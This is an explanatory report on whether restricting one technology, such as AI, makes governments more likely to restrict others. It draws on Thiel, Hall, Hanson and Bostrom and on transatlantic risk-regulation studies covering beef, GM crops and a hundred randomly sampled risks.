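# Does restricting one technology lead to restricting others?

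## What exactly is claimed, and what would count as evidence?

In this report, a restriction is a rule that bans, delays, requires a licence for, or raises the cost of developing or using a technology. Governments forbid some uses of technologies outright, keep new medicines off the market until companies have tested them, license nuclear power stations, and require certificates that raise the price of every part in an aircraft. Proposals to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) now range from licences for developers to a worldwide ban on advanced AI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

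Most of the dispute over proposals to restrict AI is about how dangerous AI is and how much good would be lost by delaying it. Some opponents raise a further objection. Its simplest version is that restricting AI makes governments more likely to restrict other technologies, such as gene editing or something not yet invented, because officials will have learned how to do it and the public will have got used to it. If they are right, anyone who judges an AI law only by its effects on AI has underestimated the harm it does.

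The writers best known for warning about restrictions on technology each claim something slightly different, and some of them, read closely, do not claim that restricting one technology leads to restricting others.

### Who makes which version

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, makes the most sweeping version of the claim, and he makes it in religious language. In autumn 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the tyrant who, in Christian prophecy, appears shortly before the end of the world. He said that this century's Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". According to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), he gave Thunberg, the climate activist, and Yudkowsky as examples. In a later lecture, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours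 of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he added the philosopher Nick Bostrom to his list of people who want world government in order to stop science.

Thiel's theology rests on a causal argument, which he had set out more fully in *Apocalypse Now*, an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution. Since 1945 people have had reason to fear that weapons could end the world. That fear, joined later by fears about climate, pandemics and AI, makes a strong global authority look like the only safe answer. To stop people from building AI, the authority would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". It would also have a motive to police opinion, since a wide range of views leads some scientists to build things they shouldn't. Nobody could move beyond its reach, which Thiel compares to living in East Germany with no escape. He also expects people in a society without growth to fight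 over a fixed amount of wealth, which would push politics further towards autocracy.

In Thiel's argument, several fears together empower one authority, which can then restrict whatever it likes; a law on AI does not itself cause other laws. Only the authority's use of that power resembles the plain claim that restricting one technology leads to restricting others, and Thiel's support for this step is thin. The existing machinery he names in the lectures (tax treaties, financial surveillance, sanctions) governs money. For technology, he offers a historical example. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay in First Things, he and Sam Wolfe write that after the atomic bomb "the world sought the means to end science". Their evidence is a 1946 film, *One World or None*, whose narrator demands worldwide control of atomic energy. The argument still needs evidence that this demand extended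 from one technology to science as a whole.

Their second essay, First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), is less useful here than its reputation suggests because it doesn't discuss regulation. It is mostly a study of what Pope Benedict XVI believed about the end times, though it mentions young people's fears of climate change, AI, demographic collapse and nuclear weapons, and a totalitarian "peace and safety" that precedes the apocalypse. It does not portray a technocrat who builds harmonized regulatory regimes, as Lichtenberg (2026) claims in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*. Lichtenberg also complains that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. That may be so, but it bears on Thiel's motives and doesn't affect the causal argument.

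The blogger Scott Alexander objects more directly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, he calls the worry about world dictatorship silly, because global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. He thinks voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it restricted their laptops.

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who spent much of his career on nanotechnology, argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that American culture turned against technology in general around 1970. His main evidence is that energy use per person in the United States, which had been growing by about 2 percent a year, went flat. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) names this break in its title. The economist Robin Hanson's review of the book, Overcoming Bias' *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*, quotes Hall as saying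 that bureaucrats took over the war on cars, supersonic flight was banned, and the nuclear industry's costs rose tenfold. Hall's explanation is that people who could take food and safety for granted devoted themselves to self-expression and causes, above all environmentalism. Thierer's *How To Get the Future We Were Promised* notes that Hall also blames incumbent companies and academics who were protecting their positions.

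If Hall is right, one change of mood produced many restrictions side by side, and the rules on reactors did not cause the ban on supersonic flight. But Hall himself points out that information technology kept advancing, whereas a culture hostile to technology as such should have restricted computers too. Jason Crawford, in The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, suggests this is because computing was the one revolution of the past half-century that needed no more power than 1970s technology could provide. But then scarce energy explains much of what Hall attributes to mood. Expensive nuclear power could keep flying cars on the ground even if no law restricted them. That would be a real harm from restricting reactors, but a different one from teaching governments to restrict more. Crawford also has doubts about the mood explanation. He argues that people seeking self-actualization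 could have taken up invention or art, and he cites the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who suggests that intellectuals had turned against industry as early as 1848. If she is right, it is unclear why the change came in 1970.

Hanson agreed with Hall but thought the account left something else unexplained. The world has many dozens of countries, and if they compete, a technology that one of them gives up should become more attractive to the rest, so American rules should not be able to stop it everywhere. In Overcoming Bias' *The World Forager Elite*, he argues that elites around the world talk to one another until they reach a consensus. Regulators then follow it, because a regulator who departs from what the others do will take far more of the blame if something goes wrong. He points to radio spectrum, where most countries copied an American system that he thinks worse than the one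 before it, and to aircraft rules, human cloning, and the speed with which health authorities changed course together early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

Hanson considers rival explanations. Regulators might all be choosing the best policy, but he rejects this because the policies often look wrong to him. For nuclear power, the great powers may have pressured other countries because of the link to weapons. A later addition, credited to John Nye, is that the few countries able to pursue a new technology set the first standards and cautious latecomers adopt them. One commenter on the post preferred a simpler explanation for aircraft, that relatives and lawyers demand action after planes crash and politicians respond. Hanson does not test these explanations against each other. He also describes a rule on one technology spreading from country to country, whereas the plain claim requires a rule to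 spread from one technology to another. Both could happen together if world elites came to share a distaste for new technology in general, but his examples do not establish that they have.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) has one of the fuller lists of what could go wrong with an AI pause. Bostrom, whom Thiel counts among the enemies of science, argues on the whole for speed, with perhaps a short halt just before full deployment. He gives fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Most concern AI and the contest over it. For example, developers could move to less scrupulous countries or go underground, military projects could continue under an exemption, box-ticking could crowd out safety work, and computing power could accumulate, so that progress resumes in a dangerous jump. Another item on the list is that a halt presented as brief could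 become what he calls a "permaban".

Three items concern society at large. A pause might bring recession and gloom, and lead people to see life as a struggle over limited resources. Agitation for a pause might radicalize some people and polarize the rest. Enforcing it might require "a strong control apparatus" that makes a totalitarian future more likely. Matthew Barnett raised a similar worry in 2023, arguing that an indefinite pause would require something like a global police state, and Jeffrey Heninger has responded to him.

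Bostrom does not suggest in any of the fourteen items that governments would go on to restrict other technologies. The item on the control apparatus comes closest, since whoever holds the apparatus could presumably use it on something else, but he does not say this. Two items suggest that a restriction, or the demand for one, can reduce support for later restrictions. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause later. If warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them lose credibility.

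### Three ways to get the same two laws

Suppose a country passes a law in 2030 requiring a licence to train large AI models, and another in 2034 requiring a licence to own a DNA synthesizer. A critic of the first law says it led to the second. The two laws could have come about in at least three ways.

A ratchet is a pattern in which rules on one technology tighten easily and rarely loosen. The country might have been tightening its DNA rules this way for years, moving from a voluntary code to a register and then to the licence, with nobody ever managing to reverse a step. AI rules may have had their own ratchet, but the two ran separately, and the DNA licence would have arrived in 2034 whatever happened to AI. A ratchet can occur without a police state. Alexander's example is California, which he says has more or less banned building houses, something that would have astonished anyone a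 century ago.

Or the AI law might have set up a licensing office with inspectors and a budget. Its director might then have looked for further work, and the drafters of the DNA bill might have copied whole clauses from the AI law. Members who had been reluctant to support licensing laboratories in 2028 might have voted for the bill after seeing licensing run smoothly elsewhere. If the bill would have failed in committee without the AI law, this would be cross-technology spillover, in which a restriction on one technology causes a restriction on another that would not otherwise have come.

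In the remaining story, a laboratory leak in 2029 destroyed public trust in scientists and in the companies that employ them. Parliament restricted AI first because a bill was ready, and DNA machines later, when its schedule allowed. The two laws have a common cause, meaning a third factor that leads to restrictions on several technologies without one restriction causing another. Hall's change of mood would be a common cause of this kind. So would the pattern Dickinson describes in *Law Proofing the Future*, in which societies from the printing press to ChatGPT first marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson considers that impulse close to inevitable, whether or not an earlier technology was restricted.

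The explanations have different consequences for someone deciding how to vote in 2030. Under spillover, defeating the AI law would also have prevented the restrictions on DNA machines. Under a common cause, it would have prevented only the restrictions on AI, since angry voters would still have wanted something done about laboratories. Under a ratchet, the danger is that the AI law itself will grow and never shrink. That may be reason enough to oppose it, but it affects only AI. Real cases will often be mixtures. A scare can get the first law passed, and the office that law creates can then make the second easier to pass. The question then is how much the office contributed to the second law.

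### Four tests for a real case

One restriction following another is weak evidence that the first led to the second, because governments restrict so many things that such pairs are easy to find. A case counts as spillover if it passes four tests, which adapt the usual requirements for a causal claim.

1. The first restriction came before the second. What matters for the second is when people began working for it, because a law of 2034 may have been sitting in a drawer since 2028.
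2. Somebody can trace how the one led to the other: staff who moved across, clauses that drafters copied, a court ruling that judges reused, legislators who cited the earlier law as their reason.
3. No common cause explains both. If distrust was already high before the first law, or a single disaster preceded the two of them, the first law may have contributed nothing.
4. There is a comparison case without the first restriction, alike in other respects, where the second did not come, or came later or in a weaker form.

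Hall's history does not clearly pass the first or third test. He attributes the restrictions to a shared mood, which would explain why they cluster in the 1970s. Thiel's argument includes a mechanism, the apparatus, but so far no case of that apparatus moving from one technology to another.

A comparison with countries that lack the first restriction is probably the hardest evidence to supply. If regulators everywhere copy one another, as Hanson argues, those countries may still adopt the second restriction from abroad, and the comparison will show no difference even where spillover occurred. Better comparisons might come from states within one federation, or from places where the first law narrowly passed or failed. Cases where a government severely restricted one technology but left related technologies unrestricted matter just as much.

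A case can fail a test even if there was spillover, because officials seldom write down that the first law made the second easier to pass or shaped how they thought about it. But a case that passes only the test of order, meaning that the first restriction came before the second, should be treated as a coincidence until someone finds more evidence.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is one suspected source of restrictions on many technologies at once. It concerns what governments should do about a risk before anyone has established the harm. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says roughly that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This lets governments act early and still weigh the downsides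 of acting. The strong version shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to introduce a technology, who must first show that it is safe. A group of scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, took that position in 1998. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version, applied consistently, forbids everything, including the precautions, because a ban carries its own risks, such as a medicine never reaching patients or a coal plant running in place of a nuclear reactor.

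A legislature might adopt the principle in general terms because of one frightening technology, and courts might then apply it to the next. That would be spillover that could be traced through legal records. Or a public already wary of everything new might demand both the principle and the particular bans. In both cases, a country that takes the principle seriously should be strict about many risks, not just one or two. Researchers have checked this prediction by comparing the United States with Europe, risk by risk.

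## Are some countries more cautious about every risk?

Many people believe that Europe is strict about every kind of risk and that the United States is not. Since 1992 the EU's treaties have based its environmental policy on the precautionary principle, which American governments have never adopted as a general rule. In 1999 Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, said that Americans allow a product if nobody has proved it risky, while people in the EU believe "something should not be authorized if there is a chance of risk" (quoted in Wiener and Rogers, 2002, *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*).

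Researchers who compare countries look at their rules, because a government's position on the precautionary principle may not match how strictly it regulates. They measure relative precaution, meaning which of two jurisdictions regulates a given risk earlier and more strictly. The United States can score high on this measure without ever mentioning the principle. *Whose Precaution After All?* (Wiener 2003) points out that the principle first became prominent in the 1970s, long after American officials had begun reviewing the safety of new medicines before sale.

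According to the political scientist David Vogel's flip-flop hypothesis, the United States regulated risk more strictly than Europe until about 1990, and Europe has been stricter since. He thinks that at any given time one of them is stricter across a broad range of risks, though he doesn't claim that either is permanently more cautious.

### Beef and blood

Jonathan Wiener is a law professor at Duke University, and Michael Rogers was a policy adviser at the European Commission. They looked closely at beef because it had caused one of the sharpest disputes between the two sides, and because mostly the same agencies handle all its risks.

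Dairy farmers can get more milk from a cow by injecting bovine somatotropin, a hormone that cows produce naturally and companies make with engineered bacteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 1993. European governments had banned it in April 1990, at first for ten years so that scientists could study it, and made the ban permanent at the end of 1999 because the injections harmed cows. They also banned the growth hormones that American ranchers give to beef cattle, and refused to import meat from treated animals. Europe was stricter in both cases, but caution was not the only motive. Officials also worried about small dairy farms and a milk surplus that they were already subsidizing.

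The United States was stricter than Europe about trade in British cattle after mad cow disease appeared in British herds in 1985. It banned British cattle and some cattle products in July 1989, though it had had no cases of its own, and extended its restrictions to all of Europe in December 1997. The European Commission stopped British exports only in March 1996, a week after the British government announced that people might be catching a fatal brain disease from beef, and it began to relax the ban within three months. But neither side was stricter about everything, even on this one disease, since Britain banned the feeding of cattle remains to cattle in 1988, nine years before the United States made a similar ban compulsory.

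The most striking case is the American rule on donated blood. In August 1999 the FDA told blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent more than six months in Britain between 1980 and 1996. Nobody had documented a case of the human form of mad cow disease passing through blood, and the FDA acknowledged this in a document that it titled a precautionary measure. The Red Cross expected the rule to exclude about 2 percent of donors. A stricter version, proposed in 2001, would have cut the national supply by 5 to 8 percent, and New York would also have lost the quarter of its blood that came from Europe. France considered a similar rule in 2000 and rejected it because blood was short, even though French officials had been tried over blood contaminated with HIV. Britain could not exclude its own residents, so it filtered white cells out of donated blood instead.

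Wiener and Rogers list many more risks on which one side was stricter. Europe was stricter about genetically modified food, toxic substances, climate change and guns. The United States was stricter about new medicines, supersonic aircraft, nuclear energy, lead in petrol, soot in the air, smoking and teenage drinking.

Wiener and Rogers tried five explanations for this pattern. One was that each government had weighed the costs and benefits for its own population. A ban on British beef, for example, was cheap for the United States and expensive for the EU. But neither side published an analysis that would show it had reasoned this way, and Wiener and Rogers found little evidence that any government had carefully weighed the risk of infected blood against the risk of a blood shortage.

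They then considered politics. Green parties win seats in Europe because of proportional representation, while the Reagan administration held American environmentalists back. These differences might make Europe stricter in general, but they don't explain why Congress passed a demanding clean air law in 1990, or why the United States was first to remove lead from petrol.

Public attitudes come closest to the shared mood that J. Storrs Hall blames for restrictions on technology. Europeans may be more afraid of the unfamiliar, but surveys found them and Americans about equally afraid of nuclear power, even though their policies on it differed. Europeans may also have stopped believing officials after a run of scandals, but distrust of government has a longer history in America. In *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*, a later review of the psychological research,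 Weber and Ancker find that people in different countries perceive risks differently, though they still consider the pattern of policies too complex for a simple explanation.

Protecting domestic producers fits the hormone bans well. It doesn't fit gun control or speed limits, where there is little trade to protect.

The last explanation is that Americans may need fewer rules in advance because they can more easily sue a company after it has harmed them. Blood fits this explanation surprisingly well, because almost every American state protects blood banks from such suits, which would leave more need for rules. American negotiators may also resist the precautionary principle in treaties because they expect American courts to enforce it, while Europeans may sign more readily because they expect their courts to be lenient. These legal differences could explain why Europe sounds more cautious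 than it is, but they don't explain which risks each side restricts.

Wiener and Rogers concluded that no single explanation accounts for the pattern. Their cases refute the claim that Europe is always stricter, but can't show whether it is usually stricter, because they chose the cases themselves, just as writers on the other side had chosen genetically modified food.

### A hundred risks drawn at random

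Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, dealt with this problem by drawing 100 risks at random from a list meant to cover everything people might want regulated. To build it, they gathered 403 lists of risks from 252 sources, mostly academic studies of what people worry about, which gave them 11,992 entries. They removed entries about places outside Europe and the United States and merged those that meant the same thing, which left 2,878 risks. They excluded almost nothing else. Far more of the entries concerned the United States than Europe, partly because the team worked in America and searched in English.

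For each risk, they then assessed whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules in each year from 1970 to 2004. A year counted as +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. They averaged the 35 yearly scores for each risk.

A side that acted early collected points until the other caught up, so acting early got no separate mark. Suppose Europe regulates a chemical in 1980 and the United States adopts an equally strict rule in 1990. Europe scores +1 for ten years and 0 in every other year, so the average is 10/35, or about 0.29. If the United States had never acted, Europe would have kept collecting points until 2004.

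Because some scores were based on little information, the researchers also rated their confidence in each score from 0 (none) to 3 (very high). In the weighted results, a score with a confidence of 3 keeps its value, and lower confidence reduces a score proportionally. For example, if the researchers had a confidence of 2 in every score for the chemical, its average would fall from 0.29 to 0.19. Two of the researchers, Denise Kall and Zheng Zhou, scored all 100 risks independently and then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

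Across all risks and years, the weighted average was 0.04, indicating slightly more caution in Europe, and the unweighted average was −0.02, indicating slightly more in the United States. Neither differed significantly from zero.

An average near zero could mean that the two sides had the same rules on everything, or that they disagreed on everything and the differences cancelled out. Hammitt and colleagues therefore also sorted the risks into ten patterns, using the unweighted scores:

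| How the two sides compared, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| US stricter throughout | 9 |
| Back and forth, or some other complex pattern | 12 |
| Towards Europe: from equal to Europe stricter | 9 |
| Towards Europe: from US stricter to equal | 7 |
| Towards Europe: from US stricter to Europe stricter | 5 |
| Towards the US: from equal to US stricter | 11 |
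| Towards the US: from Europe stricter to equal | 2 |
| Towards the US: from Europe stricter to US stricter | 1 |

The 20 risks on which one side was always stricter are the best test of whether caution is a national trait. They split 11 to 9 between the two sides, whereas Europe should have been stricter on nearly all of them if Europeans were more cautious by nature.

The individual scores are just as mixed. The researchers published their full results, with detailed case studies, in the 2011 book *The Reality of Precaution*. Fabry and Garbasso's (2014) summary of the book, which has the same title, lists the weighted score of every risk. The United States was stricter on 36 of them, including smoking, air pollution, snowboarding and sake. Europe was stricter on 31, including genetic engineering, drink driving and rising sea levels.

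### How large was the shift towards Europe?

Europe became relatively more cautious about 21 risks, and the United States about 14. Between the first five years and the last five, the average shifted towards greater European caution by 0.06 on weighted scores and 0.12 on unweighted scores. Nearly all of this shift came after about 1990, as Vogel's hypothesis predicts. The shift was largest for risks to nature, at 0.19 on weighted scores, against 0.07 for risks to health and 0.05 for risks to safety.

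A shift of 0.06 is small. It would result if 97 of the 100 risks never changed and, on the other three, the United States was clearly stricter at the start and Europe was clearly stricter at the end. Each of those three would move from −1 to +1, a change of 2, for a total of 6, which averages 0.06 over 100 risks. A shift of 0.12 would take six such risks. The real shift came from many smaller movements in both directions, but its overall size was the same as if three to six risks in a hundred had changed sides.

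The split in Europe's direction may also have been luck. If each of the 35 risks that moved was equally likely to go either way, the chance of 21 or more going in Europe's direction would be about 0.155. The chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction would be about 0.31, or nearly a third.

This calculation treats the risks as independent, but some clearly aren't. Fabry and Garbasso's list has four entries on genetic engineering, all with a score of 0.29. It also has separate entries for roller coasters, for amusement park rides, and for circuses and theme parks, all at −0.26. When entries like these move together, there are effectively fewer than 35 tosses, and a lopsided result is more likely by chance.

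The calculation also doesn't show that there was no shift. With 35 risks, fair coin tosses would produce a split of 24 to 11 or wider less than 5 percent of the time, but a narrower split more often than that. If the true odds were 60 to 40 in Europe's favour, Europe would reach 24 only about one time in five. The study is good evidence against a wholesale reversal, but it could easily have missed a moderate shift.

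Gaps in the data could also explain the shift, as the researchers acknowledge. European rules from the 1970s were harder for the American team to find than American ones. Any European rules they missed would make the United States look stricter by comparison in the early years, and Europe would then seem to catch up. The weighted scores should be less affected, because the team gave low confidence to years with poor information, and those scores do show the smaller shift.

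The two scorers also differed by about 0.10 on average, which is more than the whole weighted shift. Much of the difference came from cases where they suspected that Europe had rules but couldn't find them, which one scorer tended to record as a tie and the other as an American lead. Both found the same slight movement towards Europe after about 1990, so the direction of the trend is better supported than any claim about which side was stricter to begin with.

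### What the scores leave out

The researchers recorded a tie by default. For 12 of the 33 risks in the "equal throughout" row, including jogging and rodeo performing, they found no specific rules on either side. They also usually recorded a tie when two rules were too different to rank, such as a tax and a ban. These ties pull the average towards zero and may make the two sides look more alike than they were. This is less of a problem for the risks on which the researchers did find a difference, and those split almost evenly too.

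Some of the rankings are debatable. In 2002 Wiener and Rogers listed highway safety among the risks on which the United States was stricter, but in the random sample it scores 0.67 on Europe's side. Road rules cover speed, seat belts, alcohol and car design, so the ranking probably depends on which of these the researcher considers most important.

The sample also gives every risk equal weight, so sake counts as much as air pollution. Vogel objected that weighting risks by importance would show a larger shift towards greater European caution. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, replied that this was highly implausible, because the 5 or 6 percent of risks behind the trend would have to be many times more important than all the others.

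That reply overlooks how much the result depends on the weight given to each risk. The figure of 5 or 6 percent is what remains after 14 movements towards the United States cancel most of the 21 towards Europe, and different weights change how much cancels. If a risk counts as 1 when it moves between equal and stricter, and as 2 when it changes sides completely, the movements towards Europe add up to 26 and those towards the United States to 15. The net shift is 11 over 100 risks, or 0.11. If each of the 21 risks that moved towards Europe is three times as important as each of the other 79, the shift becomes (3 × 26 − 15) ÷ (3 × 21 + 79), or 0.44, which is four times as large.

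There is no particular reason to think that the more important risks support Vogel's argument. Wiener and colleagues point out that the United States has been stricter since 1990 on both tobacco and fine soot, probably the deadliest risks in either side's case studies. But two examples are no substitute for a score that weights all the risks by importance.

Vogel also objected that he had meant only risks caused by business, and they had a better answer to that. They judged that businesses cause at least 80 of the 100 risks, directly or indirectly. Only five of those 80 followed his pattern in full, with the United States stricter at first and Europe stricter later.

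The researchers scored only the laws themselves, so a country that passes strict laws but doesn't enforce them still scores as strict. If European law is more often aspirational, as Wiener and Rogers suspected, the scores overstate how cautious Europe is in practice.

The study's "Europe" combines rules from several countries. Where national governments made the rules, the researchers looked for the strictest, starting with Germany, Sweden, Britain, France and the Netherlands. They also used the rules of American states where these were stricter than federal law. The European rule for one risk might come from Sweden and the rule for the next from Germany, so Sweden could be cautious about every risk without this showing up in the results.

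The most important limit for the claim about spillover is that a relative score can't show both sides tightening together. Suppose neither side regulates a technology in 1975, both require a licence by 1985, and both ban it by 1995. If they act at the same time, the score is 0 in every year, as if neither had done anything. If the United States stays slightly ahead throughout, the score is −1 in every year, which still doesn't show the tightening. Wiener and Rogers thought both sides were probably among the most cautious jurisdictions in the world. If regulators everywhere follow the same elite consensus, as Robin Hanson argues, a comparison of two of them would miss it.

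### Later comparisons

Later work has extended the comparison to more sectors and to China. IRGC's *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (2017), a report by the International Risk Governance Center in Lausanne, compared the rules on food, cars, chemicals and medicines. Within each sector, it describes Europe as stricter about some risks and the United States as stricter about others. In food, Europe was stricter about antibiotics for farm animals, and the United States was stricter about trans fats and unpasteurised dairy products. Both took precautions with chicken, but different ones. American rules allow processors to wash the meat in chlorine to kill salmonella, while the EU restricts the washing and requires farmers to detect the bacteria earlier. But IRGC chose the four sectors for their importance to trade and relied on the 2005 study for the overall picture, so its report is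 not an independent check on the average.

Legal scholars still contrast the two systems. *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks* (Leonelli, 2022) analyses them with two ideal models, one based on evidence and the other on which risks are socially acceptable. This contrast need not conflict with the scores, because officials in two places can give quite different reasons for their rules and still be about equally strict.

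The comparison with China is more of a test, because few people would expect the two countries to be close. Jianhua Xu and Wiener scored the strictness of each country's written rules on 45 randomly chosen environmental risks as of January 2017, and they describe the results in The Regulatory Review's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Environmental Risk Regulation*. The United States was stricter on 27, China on 13, and they were equal on five. On average, the United States scored as stricter by only 0.06. Xu and Wiener take this as further evidence against national styles of regulation, since each country was stricter on some risks, and for nearly half of the 45, some rules were stricter in the United States and others in China.

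Their count gives the idea of a national tendency more support than they suggest. If each of the 40 risks that the two countries treated unequally were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 27 to 13 would happen only about 4 percent of the time. Environmental risks overlap, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, the United States seems to have been stricter than China on most environmental risks, though usually not by much. Wealth or an earlier start could explain this just as well as temperament, and data from a single date can't show which is responsible. The comparison also leaves out enforcement, where the gap between the two countries might well be larger.

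A team led by Brendon Swedlow, who co-wrote the 2005 study, is building a larger comparison of the United States, Europe and China. *Constructing a Collaborative Research Platform*, by Swedlow, Erdal and colleagues, gives preliminary rankings of risks by their size and by how much effort governments put into regulating them. Rankings like these could eventually settle whether important risks follow a different pattern from trivial ones.

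### Does this count against spillover?

If one country is more cautious than another in general, its rules should be stricter on most risks. Neither the United States nor Europe is stricter than the other on most risks, and because the researchers selected the risks at random, they are unlikely to have picked exceptions by chance.

Even a uniformly cautious country would have a mixture of scores, because being strict about one risk can mean accepting another. Diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide than petrol cars but more soot. By 2010, diesels made up more than half of new cars in Europe, which gave priority to the climate, but only about 1 percent in the United States, which was stricter about soot. Such trade-offs can explain some opposite scores, but it is hard to see how they could explain those for smoking or snowboarding.

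Hammitt and colleagues compared how strict European and American rules were without examining what caused them, so they did not test for spillover, where a law on one risk makes a law on another more likely. If spillover occurred in both places, the effects could cancel out in the comparison. Spillover might also occur only between closely related technologies, such as hormones and genetically modified crops, and would then be hard to detect in a sample that includes burglary and childbearing. Few of the hundred risks are new technologies of the kind that critics of AI regulation have in mind.

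The result weighs against the strongest version of the claim, that any restriction makes every other restriction much more likely. If that were true, whichever side began with more restrictions would tend to add more, and after 35 years it should have been ahead on most risks. Neither side was, though the claim could still hold if both started level and added restrictions at the same pace.

Two of the book's case studies test the narrower idea that a country that restricts one risk will go on to restrict similar ones. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer. According to Fabry and Garbasso, American use of the two main CFCs fell by about 45 percent between 1974 and 1985, while European use rose by 10 percent. Greenhouse gases pose a similar problem in many ways, since they too build up in the atmosphere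 for decades and do their damage worldwide. But Europe led in restricting them, and the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol without ever ratifying it. American chemical companies had good substitutes for CFCs to sell, while nothing comparable existed for coal and oil. The CFC restrictions may still have made some later rule on greenhouse gases easier to pass, but they did not make the United States stricter than Europe.

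## Did food scares make Europe cautious in general?

The best comparative case for spillover comes from European food in the 1990s. British officials assured people for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced that it had probably given ten people a fatal brain disease. By late 1998 the European Union had stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops, which have no connection with cattle disease. If dealing with one danger ever led Europeans to restrict an unrelated technology, we should see that effect here.

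According to David Vogel's flip-flop hypothesis, Europe overtook the United States as the stricter regulator around 1990. He attributes much of this shift to the food scares. He developed the argument over more than a decade, most fully in his 2012 book *The Politics of Precaution*.

### Vogel's explanation

In an earlier version, *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States*, Vogel (2003) dated the change to the mid-1980s and attributed it to regulatory failures, politics and EU law.

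The failures began before mad cow disease became a crisis. In 1988 newspapers reported dead seals in the North Sea, a chemical fire on the Loire and contaminated drinking water in Cornwall. Vogel links more than 1,000 deaths among French haemophiliacs to officials' handling of HIV-contaminated blood, for which courts sentenced three senior medical officials to prison. France severely restricted asbestos only in 1996, after seven other European countries had banned it, though a government study estimated that it killed about 2,000 people a year. Many people concluded that officials had put business ahead of health.

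European politics also changed. Until the late 1980s, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark usually wanted stricter European rules, while Britain, France and Italy resisted them. That resistance then weakened, and by 1999 Green parties were in government in Germany, France, Italy and Belgium. New members also contributed to the change. *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*, a short brief by Vogel for the Scholars Strategy Network, notes that Sweden, Finland and Austria, which all had strict environmental policies, joined the EU in 1995, just as Republicans hostile to regulation took control of the US Congress.

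Meanwhile the EU was gaining power over health and the environment. The Single European Act, in force from 1987, gave environmental policy a basis in the treaties for the first time, and the Maastricht Treaty of 1993 added the precautionary principle.

Vogel thinks Americans had been through much the same thing a generation earlier, with the thalidomide scandal of 1962, the toxic waste at Love Canal and the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. Each led to stricter rules. After 1989 the United States had no failure on that scale, and Americans paid more attention to rules that had been too strict. School districts had spent billions of dollars removing asbestos, which the Environmental Protection Agency admitted in 1992 was a waste. AIDS activists got the government to approve medicines faster. In 1996 Congress replaced an absolute ban on pesticides that might cause cancer with a rule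 that weighs their risks against their benefits.

This American history fits poorly with the idea that restrictions lead to more restrictions. Most of the rules of the 1970s and 1980s stayed in force, which fits a ratchet effect, but the United States became slower to add new ones. Some of the strictest rules seem to have made people more sceptical of regulation.

### From beef to maize

During the large outbreak of mad cow disease in 1989 and 1990, the European Community banned the sale of meat from infected cattle for human consumption but otherwise mostly accepted British assurances. The European Commission took advice from a veterinary committee that had a British chairman and largely followed the thinking of the British agriculture ministry. When the assurances proved wrong in 1996, people lost trust in the scientists and officials who had given them.

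GM soybeans were arriving in European food at about the same time. An official of Monsanto, which developed them, said of the British government's false reassurance, "That wound still has not healed." British newspapers became much more hostile to GM food, and the share of Britons who strongly opposed it rose from 29 percent in 1996 to 40 percent in 1998.

This affected decisions about a type of GM maize made by the Swiss company Novartis. France recommended that the EU approve it, but seven other countries objected. Three scientific committees found in its favour in December 1996, and the Commission authorized it the next month. The French agriculture ministry then allowed farmers to grow it, but the prime minister, Alain Juppé, blocked it a week later. His successor, Lionel Jospin, allowed it again in February 1998, although the science had not changed. Environmental groups and a farmers'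 union sued, and in September 1998 France's highest administrative court ruled that the government had not properly applied the precautionary principle. Austria, Luxembourg, Germany and Italy kept GM maize out despite European approval.

In July 1999 the Commission suspended the approval procedure because it feared losing still more authority if it continued. Approvals had already stopped by then. That same year dioxin, a toxic chemical, had turned up in Belgian food, and the Belgian government fell.

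### Did the beef ban cause the GM ban?

Mad cow disease could explain why European governments refused to approve new GM crops, since the refusal came after the 1996 crisis, but it can't explain European caution in general. Those governments banned growth hormones in beef in 1985, so they were already stricter than the United States about hormones. They also passed a special law on GM crops in 1990, though Vogel says it was not very different from American practice at first.

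The beef crisis could plausibly have increased opposition to GM food by making people distrust regulators, but the British survey supports this only weakly. Its first reading is from 1996, the year of the crisis, so it can't show what people thought before. Nearly three-quarters of the strong opposition recorded in 1998 was already there in 1996, and the rise between those years coincided with the arrival of GM soy and a Greenpeace campaign. Vogel also reports that 90 percent of Americans believed what their agriculture department said about biotechnology, whereas only 12 percent of Europeans trusted their national regulators. The gap is large, but the two figures measure different things, and neither shows that the beef crisis caused the distrust.

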